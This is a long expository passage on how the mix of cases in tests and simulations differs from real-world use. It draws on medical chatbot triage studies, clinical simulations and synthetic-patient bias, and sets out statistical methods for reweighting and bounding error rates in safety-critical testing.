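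For the same reason, these records can't show how often a mismatch does no harm. More than 60 Patriot fire units took part in the invasion, and most shot down no friendly aircraft, although many of their crews had presumably had similar training. The figure for Afghanistan also doesn't give the chance that a soldier will misidentify a civilian, because nobody counted the encounters in which soldiers looked at a farmer and correctly decided not to shoot. The closest equivalent for Patriot would be a log of every friendly aircraft that the computer classed as a missile, even briefly, whether or not a crew fired at it.

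## Clinical simulations compared with practice

Hospitals treat emergencies every week, so they can score the same doctor on simulated and real patients and count successes as well as failures, whereas a board of inquiry meets only after something has gone wrong. Any difference between the two scores is hard to explain. Performance may drop in practice because the mix of cases is harder, which is sampling bias, but it may also drop for reasons that are not sampling bias, such as unrealistic simulated cases or real patients behaving in ways the simulation left out.

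### Residents in simulated and real emergencies

Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation versus real-world performance*, compared how emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, performed in simulation and in practice. In both settings, assessors used the same form to judge how far they could trust a resident to treat a critically ill patient without supervision. All 28 residents agreed to take part, but 11 had too few scores from one setting or the other, so the analysis covers 17.

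The correlation between residents' average scores in simulation and at work was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 17 residents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. Some of the correlation may reflect seniority, because the group ranged from first-year to fifth-year residents, and a fifth-year will usually outscore a first-year on almost any set of cases.

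The simulated examinations used four cases:

- a cardiac arrest caused by internal bleeding;
- a dangerous heart rhythm caused by a heart attack;
- a flare-up of chronic lung disease in a patient who needed a breathing tube;
- a slow heartbeat caused by too much potassium in the blood.

The 64 real cases were more varied. They included 23 cardiac arrests, nine cases of respiratory failure, and 15 in a mixed group that covered sepsis and internal bleeding. The other 17, about a quarter, were seizures, strokes, resuscitations of children, and cases of poisoning or altered consciousness. None of the four simulated cases covered these.

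A correlation can easily fail to show such a gap. If unfamiliar cases lowered every resident's score at work by the same number of points, the correlation would not change.

Residents averaged 4.19 at work and 3.34 in simulation. The simulation figure looks too low, because the in-person scores for the four cases average about 3.7. Even a real gap would not show that the emergencies at work were easier. Residents and their supervisors chose which real cases to assess and may have favoured the ones that went well, so the workplace scores may also have a sampling bias.

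The assessors also seem to have paid attention to different things. At work they commented mostly on leadership and overall management, and in simulation on specific steps, such as how soon the resident began pacing the heart. Weersink and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of assessments may not be comparable. Their study can't separate the effect of the case mix from that of the setting. A larger study could start to do so by comparing scores on cardiac arrests alone.

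Weersink and colleagues found little earlier research comparing simulation with practice for work as complex as resuscitation. Most studies covered procedures, often using small and biased samples. They also argue that simulation may be the only way to check that a doctor can manage critical but rare situations. That is a good reason to simulate rare emergencies, but their rarity also means there will be few real cases to check the scores against.

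### Unannounced actors

Researchers can control the case in a real clinic by sending an actor with a rehearsed set of complaints. The doctor has usually agreed to such visits in advance but doesn't know which patient is the actor. If the same doctor also treats the same case in an announced examination, case mix cannot explain a difference between the two scores. Time pressure might explain it, or the doctor might try harder when someone is watching. In the second case, a lower score in the clinic would be a form of test recognition. The laboratory effect in mammography shows that the difference between test and clinic performance can depend on what researchers measure.

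An actor making an unannounced visit can describe chest pain or a family problem that makes it hard to take medicine on time, but cannot show a stroke on a brain scan or safely undergo surgery. Such visits are therefore useful for testing how doctors ask questions and give advice, but they could not have replaced most of the real emergencies in Kingston.

### Members of the public who consult a language model

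The usefulness of a chatbot's medical advice depends on what users tell it and what they do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Every condition used the same ten scenarios, so the mix of cases could not cause differences between conditions.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain each scenario. Each participant imagined being the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use any source they would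 normally use at home.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a third version, another language model played the patient and consulted the chatbot.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

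People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Users often left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

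The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. Users named a correct condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers, about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. About 39% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct, only slightly more than if users had picked from the suggestions at random.

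These users lost correct answers on common conditions, so adding rarer diseases to the test would not have helped them. A tester who saw only the models' own scores might have added them anyway, blaming the drop on easy test cases. Bean and colleagues warn that results might differ for rare conditions or less typical presentations, where users would have less idea which symptoms to mention, but their study does not measure any further loss in those cases.

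Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. For choosing a course of action, each extra percentage point of accuracy among simulated users on a scenario went with only 0.20 to 0.33 extra points among real users, depending on the model. Perfect prediction would have given one extra point. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' accuracy.

The simulated users also varied far too little. Each combination of model and scenario ran ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never. The 300 conversations therefore provided little more information about that choice than 30 would have.

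Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using a model. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark to match the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The participants were still acting. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to follow good advice, but may also be too frightened to describe the pain clearly. The experiment isolates the effect of users' behaviour in a staged task, but doesn't show how large that effect would be among sick people. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

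### Chatbot triage of mild and severe cases

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, performs triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They gave it 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions, and collected 960 answers. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot did well on the two middle levels of urgency but recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases and too little in 52% of emergencies. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives error rates of 35% and 48% for the same two groups, but these appear to be the shares of correct answers.

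The chatbot's results in practice would depend heavily on who uses it. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 users have a non-urgent problem and 10 have an emergency. At the reported rates, the chatbot would recommend too much care to about 455 people and too little to about five. The overall error rate would mostly reflect the 455 overestimates, even though any of the five underestimates could be fatal.

The 52% figure also comes from a narrow set of cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the released data and found that only four of the 60 cases had the emergency department as their sole correct answer. Two involved a severe asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. epocrates reports that the chatbot correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke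 and anaphylaxis, but those cases apparently don't count toward the 52%.

The chatbot recommended too little care in 28 of the 32 answers about asthma (88%) but only five of the 32 about ketoacidosis (16%). The headline error rate is the average of these two rates because the test had equal numbers of each. If ketoacidosis made up nine in ten of these emergencies and asthma the rest, the error rate would be about 23%, compared with about 80% if the proportions were reversed. Neither estimate would include strokes, heart attacks or other emergencies.

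The measured error rate also depends on which versions of each case are used. Some versions of each case played down the symptoms, which made the chatbot much more likely to recommend less urgent care. It recommended too little care for only one of the four emergencies in their basic versions. To estimate the error rate in real use, a tester would need to know how often patients or their relatives play down an emergency.

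Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested six other AI models on the basic versions of the same 60 cases. They kept the medical facts the same but varied the wording and the answer format. The original prompt was like an exam question in that the model had to answer with one of four letters and was not allowed to ask for more information.

| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Too little care, four emergencies |
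|---|---|---|
| Original wording, exam-style answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The case mix was the same in every row, so it can't explain these differences. The overall score varied by less than six percentage points, while the error rate on emergencies tripled.

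Many of these errors are debatable. When the prompts used the patient's wording and the models could answer freely, the advice for every emergency marked as under-triaged fell in the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed two such answers, one on each disease, considered them appropriate and safe, but two answers are far too few to show that the advice was safe in general.

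Forcing a choice had the opposite effect on another asthma case, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues had created themselves. When three models had to answer with a letter, they chose emergency care in none, four and six of 25 attempts. When they could answer freely, all three recommended it every time. Exam-style questions can therefore make a chatbot look either better or worse than it does when it answers freely.

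Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not fully separate what the models advised from how their answers were scored. Each format produced new answers, and two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the free-text answers, including their own. The team also tested the models outside any consumer product, so the table doesn't show how ChatGPT Health would have performed in each format.

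The models also did better on cases that included measurements such as blood tests, which made up half of the set. With free answers in the patient's wording, they were right in 84.7% of these cases and 72.6% of cases with symptoms alone. If nine in ten real users had no measurements, the overall score of 78.7% would fall to about 74%. But this correction assumes that the cases without measurements are realistic, which is doubtful. Someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes could normally check their glucose, yet the test removed that reading and kept the same correct answer.

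Mount Sinai's announcement of the ChatGPT Health study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, lists children's care, medication safety and languages other than English as areas for further work. Rare diseases need a separate test, because a chatbot can choose the right level of urgency without recognising the disease. If it sends someone with an unusual infection to hospital for the wrong reason, a triage test will still count the answer as correct.

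### Patients written by language models

Developers can also build large tests cheaply by having language models write the cases, but a model asked for a patient with a particular disease may write a textbook one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had language models write a separate set of cases under a doctor's direction. In the ketoacidosis case, the patient had gone three days without insulin and had vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity-smelling breath. AI models recommended the emergency department every time. In the original test, the ketoacidosis was at an earlier stage. When six models answered freely about the version without measurements, they recommended going to the emergency department immediately in only three to six of 12 attempts, depending on which language model graded the answers. The two tests used partly different models, but the comparison suggests that a textbook case can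 be much easier, even with the same diagnosis.

Generated patients are also less varied demographically than real ones. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 generated were women. Roughly a quarter of real patients with the disease are men. A test with 20 of GPT-4's patients would have a 54% chance of including no men, whereas a test with 20 real patients would almost certainly include at least one.

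A model can produce this bias even if each patient it writes is plausible. Suppose 60% of patients with a disease are women. A model that writes one patient at a time and always chooses the more likely sex will make all of them women. Something similar may have happened in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, where all 40 plastic-surgery patients were women although the prompts didn't specify a sex. None was a child or an older adult.

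Newer models still show this bias. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* reports on 36,000 patient descriptions covering 18 conditions, generated by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For every condition, the racial mix differed significantly from U.S. statistics. Across conditions, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44% and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%.

Instructing a language model to follow real demographic statistics may not make its simulated patients representative. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told five models to use real racial distributions and avoid stereotypes. Each model generated 100 patients for each of ten diseases, and every model's patients still differed significantly from the real racial distribution for every disease. Drawing each patient's age, sex and race from real data first, then having the model write only the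 rest, would be more reliable.

The age distribution of simulated patients can also be wrong. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, had two older OpenAI models each generate 250 British patients without specifying who they should be. Compared with the census, very young and older people were missing. The shortage of older people is probably even greater relative to actual patients, because older people need more medical care.

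How much these distortions change a score depends on whether some groups are harder to diagnose or treat than others. Xing and Gouliev tested this for race by changing only the patient's stated race in ten real emergency cases. They found no significant differences in how GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 ranked the correct diagnoses, but eight significant differences for Grok 3. A wrong racial mix might therefore hardly affect the first two models' scores on this task. Missing age groups are probably a bigger problem, since the same disease can produce different symptoms in an infant, a young adult and an 80-year-old, and changing only the stated age would not test for this.

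Generated patients also tend to be too cooperative. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) compares generated replies with those of real patients and finds the generated ones polite and well organised, with too little emotion and individual character. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counsellors who practised with simulated clients generally found them realistic but wanted more resistance and ambivalence. Most of the simulated clients seemed ready to change their behaviour, so a counsellor could do well with them and still not know how to help someone who came only because a court or a spouse insisted.

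Patients simulated by language models may be especially poor at representing people who misunderstand medical advice. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), which used hospital discharge instructions as a test, found that language models were worse at representing women and less educated patients. It also notes that people who understand instructions are easier to model than people confused by them. Confused patients are a separate class of case that hospitals have good reason to test.

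*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. GPT-4o's simulated patients came close to those played by three doctors, and replacing GPT-4o with another model left the AI doctors' results largely unchanged. But doctors know which symptoms matter and how to describe them, so they too may be unrealistically good patients. Two language models can also agree because they leave out the same kinds of people.

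An alternative is to build test cases from real records. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* does this to reflect how often different complaints occur across a population, but it warns that random sampling can include many similar common cases and omit rare but critical ones. If testers add rare cases, they can reweight the score using the real frequencies from the records, at least for conditions that someone recognised and recorded.

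### Hypothetical cases in cancer care and battlefield triage

Concern about invented patients predates today's chatbots. IBM worked with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. In 2018, the medical news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that the specialists had trained the program on hypothetical patients rather than real ones, and that it had sometimes made unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

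The hypothetical patients may have lacked the complications and combinations of illnesses that real ones have, which would be a sampling bias. The descriptions may also have been unrealistic, or the program may have learned the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital, which resembles the confirmation bias in patient simulators. The reported errors alone are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

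DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, combines military and clinical testing. It studies algorithms for difficult decisions such as battlefield triage, where a medic with too few supplies must choose whom to treat first. The programme focuses on choices about which experienced people disagree, and on whether an algorithm decides as a particular trusted person would. Its scenarios therefore need to contain dilemmas, such as a medic's choice between treating a badly wounded soldier and treating two civilians who are more likely to survive.

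This selection suits the programme's purpose, because a casualty whom everyone would treat first can't show whose judgement an algorithm follows. But the score doesn't measure the share of real triage decisions that the algorithm would get right. Most of those decisions may be routine, and some may be difficult for another reason, such as a wound hidden under clothing. A scenario that states each casualty's injuries tests the choice between patients, but not whether the algorithm can find out what is wrong with them.

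Comparing such scores with practice would be harder than in Kingston, where supervisors could at least judge whether a resident had treated a patient well. When experts disagree about whom to treat first, a casualty's death does not show that the medic chose wrongly, and the records would not show what would have happened if the medic had chosen differently.

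## How the error can be bounded

A tester who knows which classes of cases occur in the field, and how often, can correct a score for a wrong mix of cases. With less knowledge, the tester may still be able to bound the error. Engineers who test reactor and vehicle software have developed good methods for classes that somebody can name, but the methods are much weaker for unanticipated cases.

### Testing each class separately

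The simplest correction is reweighting. The tester measures the error rate in each class, multiplies it by that class's share of the field mix and adds up the results. In the checkpoint example, this turns an exercise score of 1.28% into the field rate of 2.06%. Reweighting also works for old tests and, as Wiesbrock points out, labelling old test cases with their class is easier than building a new representative test set.

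The reweighted error rate is unstable when a class has few tests. Suppose an exercise has 500 encounters, of which 400 are with plain combatants, 99 are with plain civilians and one is a hard case. Hard cases are 0.2% of the test mix but 2% of the field mix, so reweighting counts that one encounter ten times. Assume the system's measured error rates on the plain classes match its true rates. The reweighted error rate is then about 1.3% if the system handles the hard case correctly and about 3.3% if it fails.

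The standard error of a reweighted score is the square root of Σf²e(1 − e)/n, where n is the number of tests in each class. Here it is 1.1 percentage points, more than half of the score, and most of it comes from the one hard case. Dividing the same 500 encounters into 294 plain combatants, 165 plain civilians and 41 hard cases would halve the standard error. This division follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which minimizes the standard error for a given total number of tests by making n proportional to f√(e(1 − e)). The rule requires a guess at the error rates, but a rough guess is enough, since a division into 300, 150 and 50 does almost as well.

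The field mix is often harder to obtain than the error rates. Ten features with three possible values each, such as light, clothing and distance, define 59,049 classes, too many to count encounters in each. Wiesbrock, who works on driverless trains, proposes stating how common each value of each feature is, then describing only the links between features, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Software then calculates the share of every combination from this information.

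Links between conditions can greatly change the weights. If 20% of encounters happen at night and 5% involve a hidden weapon, a tester who treats the two as unrelated will conclude that 1% of encounters involve a hidden weapon at night. If fighters hide weapons only at night, the true share is 5%, and the reweighted score gives these encounters a fifth of the weight they should have. Even so, Wiesbrock reports that in his experiments a rough model of the field mix was significantly better than spreading tests evenly over the combinations of conditions.

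### A bound for a changed field mix

Reweighting gives an estimate for only one field mix. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) bounds the probability of failure for a system that has passed all its tests but may meet a different mix in use. Bishop and Povyakalo had in mind software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The international standard IEC 61508 allows this kind of calculation only if the test mix matches the field mix, and Bishop and Povyakalo wanted a bound that doesn't require this.

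Suppose a performer passes all n tests in each class. As in the rule of three, if its true error rate in a class is e, its chance of passing that class's tests was at most exp(−ne). Its chance of passing every test in every class was therefore at most exp(−Σne). At 95% confidence, the tester rules out any set of error rates that would have given the performer less than a 5% chance of a clean record. With α for that 5%, all the remaining sets satisfy

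Σne ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side is about 3. It works like a budget, because the error rates can be high in one class only if they are low in the others. The error rate in the field is Σfe, which is the same as Σ(f/n)(ne). Each unit of the budget adds f/n to it, so in the worst case the whole budget goes to the class with the highest ratio of field share to number of tests:

field error rate ≤ max(f/n) × ln(1/α)

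If the mix of cases in testing matches the mix in real use, f/n (a class's share of real use divided by its number of tests) is the same for every class, and the rule of three gives the bound. If the mixes differ, one undertested class can determine the whole bound. Bishop and Povyakalo show this with 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes.

| Class | Tests | Expected field share |
|---|---|---|
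| 1 | 234 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% |

With the expected field mix, the 95% bound is 0.1%. If class 3 grows by 10 percentage points at the expense of class 5, the bound rises to 4.0%. Six clean tests can rule out only error rates above 39%, and class 3 now makes up 10.2% of the field. (The simple formula gives 5.1%, because the exponential is a rough approximation with so few tests.)

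| Tests | Field mix | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | As expected | 0.1% |
| Original 3,000 | Class 3 grows by 10 points | 4.0% |
| 300 extra in class 3 | Any one class grows by 10 points | 0.23% |
| 300 extra in every class | Any one class grows by 10 points | 0.1% |

The 300 extra tests in class 3 fully compensate for growth in that class. If the growth happens in class 1 instead, the bound is 0.23%, because 234 tests would have to cover 17.8% of the field. Restoring the bound to 0.1% regardless of which class grows takes 1,500 extra tests, a 50% increase over the original number.

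Smaller precautions add few tests. Bounding the error at 0.1% with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests with no failures. If there are also 50 very rare classes, giving each at least five tests adds no more than 250. The bound then holds as long as none of those classes makes up more than about 0.1% of field cases.

The simple formula is too pessimistic for a class with fewer than three tests, because it can assign that class an error rate above 100%. Suppose a better system passes all 500 encounters at the checkpoint, including the one hard case. The formula gives a bound of 6.0%, although hard cases are only 2% of the field. The tester can instead assume that the system fails every hard case, which uses one of the three units in the budget, and apply the other two to plain civilians, the class with the next highest ratio. This lowers the bound to 2.6%.

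Averaging the ratios f/n instead of taking the highest can make the bound dangerously low, even though it seems reasonable. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger in effect does this. For the changed mix in the five-class example, it gives a bound well under 1%, when the true bound is 4.0%.

The Bishop–Povyakalo bound also requires a test with no failures. Reactor engineers can fix the software after a failure and restart the test, but most AI systems and people will make some mistakes however often they are retrained. Wiesbrock gives a formula that allows for failures. If the true error rate is 0.5% and the tester wants to show that it is below 1%, with a 5% risk of a false pass and a 5% risk of a false fail, the test needs about 3,100 cases, drawn in the proportions found in the field. About 300 cases would be enough if the person or system being tested made no errors.

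### Importance sampling and severity weights

In a computer simulation, the tester can generate rare cases more often than they occur in the field and give each one less weight to compensate, a method called importance sampling. If hidden weapons appear in 20% of simulated encounters and 1% of real ones, each failure on a hidden weapon counts as one-twentieth of a failure. The weight of any case is its probability in the field divided by its probability in the simulation.

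A tester needs about 100 million ordinary runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative standard error of 10%. A few thousand runs may be enough if the simulation concentrates on the conditions that cause the failure.

Importance sampling concentrates simulation runs on the conditions likely to cause failures, but it has to cover all of them. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a tester who misses one group of failures can get an estimate that is far too low and looks precise. For example, suppose a camera fails when the temperature is at least four standard deviations above average or at least three below. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the true failure probability is about 0.14%. A tester who knows only about the heat failures centres the simulation on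 the upper threshold. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be about 0.003%, with an apparent standard error of 2% of that figure. The estimate is 44 times too low because, almost certainly, none of the runs will have included a temperature cold enough to make the camera fail.

Arief and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict which conditions cause failure, with a margin that makes the predicted failure region at least as large as the real one. The tester then estimates the probability of that larger region, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound is guaranteed only if any case more extreme than a failing case also fails. This is plausible for fog, since a camera that misses a man in light fog will probably miss him in thick fog. It is much less plausible for disguise, because clothing, posture and behaviour don't have a natural order from easy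 to hard.

Because of the prevalence effect, importance sampling suits software that judges each case separately better than it suits people.

Testers sometimes also weight cases by severity. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) do this for driverless cars in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*. After t clean tests in a class, they use Laplace's rule to estimate its failure probability as 1/(t + 2), then multiply this by the class's field share. For a dangerous event such as a burst tyre, they also multiply by its likelihood and the harm a failure would cause.

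The weighted sum measures expected harm and is no longer an error rate or a percentage of encounters. If an error on a hard case at the checkpoint is ten times as bad as any other error, the sum is 0.70 + 0.56 + 8.00 = 9.26. If it is 20 times as bad, the sum is 17.26. The sum can still help decide where to test next. The argument behind the Bishop–Povyakalo bound also works for harm if each class's field share f is multiplied by its severity s, so extra tests help most in the class where fs/n is highest.

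One weakness of Haensel and colleagues' estimate is that it grows with the number of classes. With matching mixes, each class adds roughly 1/N to the estimated failure probability, where N is the total number of tests. For the five classes above, the estimate is 0.16%, which is higher than the 95% bound. With 50 classes and the same 3,000 tests, it would be more than 1%, even if every test was clean.

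Their method also updates the field mix after release, using data from all the cars on the road, and adds tests if the estimated risk exceeds a ceiling. A military or hospital tester could do the same with logs of patrols or admissions. However, the update just adds new counts to old ones, so the estimate can lag well behind a sudden change. For example, after 10,000 encounters in one city, the first 1,000 in another make up only 9% of the estimated mix.

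### Estimating the share of classes nobody has seen

Every method so far needs a list of classes. For classes missing from the list, a tester can estimate their combined share of the field mix. The standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of classes that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

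Suppose a unit logs 200 encounters on patrol and sorts them into classes afterwards:

- nine common classes account for 188 encounters;
- three classes appear twice each, which makes six encounters;
- six classes appear once each, which makes another six.

The estimate is 6/200, so about 3% of future encounters should belong to a class that isn't yet in the log. This estimate comes from treating each logged encounter in turn as if it were new and checking whether the other 199 include its class. In six of the 200 cases, they don't.

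For a sample of this size, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points and a 95% upper limit of 5.8%. If the performer also has a clean record that limits errors on known classes to 0.1% of field cases, its total error rate is at most about 5.9%, with 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. Untested classes account for nearly all of the 5.9%.

The encounters have to come from the field, because the designers of an exercise choose every class in it, and the number of classes that appear once reflects their choices. The estimate also depends on how finely the unit sorts its encounters. If it treats every encounter as unique, the estimated unseen share is 100%, and if it uses only "armed" and "unarmed", the share will be close to zero.

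The worst problem for military use is that an encounter counts as new only if someone recognizes it as new. A sentry who lets a disguised fighter through will record him as a farmer, so the estimate misses the cases that deceive people best. Hospital records suit the method better because later tests or a patient's return often correct a wrong first diagnosis.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

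The bounds above don't use anything the tester knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The tester assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and these probabilities together are called the prior. The tester then updates them with the test results. If the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

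Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the tester. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. In this version, the tester states only a confidence θ that the error rate is no higher than some target ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the tester wants to make, that the error rate is at most p.

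When there are no failures, the worst prior has just two possibilities. With probability θ the error rate is exactly ε, the highest that the tester's belief allows. Otherwise it is just above p, because a system that barely misses the requirement is the hardest bad system to expose. After n clean cases, the confidence that the error rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

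By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 hard cases without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails on at most 1% of such cases. For a target of 0.1%, the number of cases required under conservative Bayesian inference varies widely with the tester's prior confidence.

| Confidence beforehand that the error rate is at most 0.1% | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
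| 10% | 569 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal accidents. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the tester was 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if the tester was 10% confident.

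A developer could cut the number of cases by three-quarters by claiming 90% prior confidence when only 50% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on evidence such as the record of similar systems, or a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly. Such evidence exists for emergency brakes, but there is hardly any for software that recognises disguised combatants, so a high prior confidence in that software would be difficult to defend.

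The method becomes strict after a failure. For one claim that Zhao and colleagues examine, a single death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the rate is below the target ε, because the tester never stated a belief about lower rates.

### From the exercise to the field

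Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven safely in City A and will move to City B. The same mathematics applies to a performer who moves from an exercise to the field. The tester adds a second belief, held with confidence φ, that the new setting is no harder than the old one.

If φ is 100%, every clean mile in City A counts in City B. If φ is 99%, a car that has driven the required 69 million clean miles in City A needs another 19 million in City B. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in City A. The requirement can be higher in City B because the tester has stated a direct belief about safety only for City A. For City B, the tester has only a comparison between the two cities, which may well be wrong.

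The formula implies that extending an exercise may not be enough to establish confidence in field performance. A tester might be 90% confident that a performer meets its target in the exercise and 80% confident that the field is no harder. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, there is a 70% chance that the performer is good enough in both settings, a 10% chance that it is good enough in neither, and a 20% chance that it does extremely well in the exercise but isn't good enough in the field. Clean exercise results can eliminate the 10%, but they are never evidence against the 20%. Confidence in field performance therefore cannot rise above 70/90, or 78%, in this case, however long the exercise lasts. To be more confident, the tester needs results from the field or a better reason to believe that the exercise is hard enough.

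### Incomplete records, dependent cases and unreliable judges

Field results are rarely as complete as simulator results. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. They examine what happens when the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger.

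Leaving out the kind of failure makes no difference when there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after just one. Suppose a tester knows that the monitor missed a danger and cannot rule out that a good monitor never does so. Under the worst prior, that single miss proves the monitor bad, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. A tester who knows only that a failure occurred would calculate a finite number of successes and mistake it for the cautious answer. Even if the tester can state a minimum rate for each kind of failure, leaving out the kind can make the calculated number of required successes about 1,000 times too low.

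These extremes depend on worst-case priors, and some of the calculations involve trillions of decisions, so the error at a checkpoint would not be a factor of 1,000, though it would probably be in the same direction. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Recording the type of each failure is simpler, so a checkpoint log should state whether soldiers stopped a harmless civilian or let a fighter through.

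The log must also record failures accurately. Failures are easy to recognize for a reactor, which should shut down in every simulated emergency. At a checkpoint, nobody may ever learn that a man the sentry waved through was a fighter. If the judge notices only half of all failures, the budget in the Bishop–Povyakalo argument doubles, and so does the bound. If the judge never notices failures in one class, that class is in effect untested, however many cases the log contains.

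An intervention makes judging harder still, because it can remove the evidence. If a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether it would have crashed without braking. The same kind of question arises when a soldier shoots a man reaching into his coat, at least if the coat is empty. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise for cars, but they leave errors in these judgements out of their model.

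Cases must also be independent. Bishop and Povyakalo can assume this because reactor software restarts from the same state after each shutdown. Soldiers and nurses, however, learn, get tired and talk to each other about the last case. Conditions in a log of real use can also stay easy for a long time. Salako and Muhammad find that if the tester has any doubt about independence, a longer clean record at first raises the worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero, because a very long run of successes starts to look like evidence that nothing difficult happened. Ten thousand clean encounters during a quiet fortnight are much weaker evidence than the same number spread over a year and several districts.

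All of these results hold only until the system or its surroundings change. Salako and Muhammad advise applying theirs only during periods without environmental changes or significant software updates.

### An enemy who chooses the mix

In medicine, the field mix changes for reasons unrelated to the test. An epidemic can fill a ward with one disease within weeks, but a disease doesn't become more common because a triage tool fails to recognise it. In war, an enemy who discovers that a disguise works will use it more often, so the field share of a class rises with the performer's error rate in that class.

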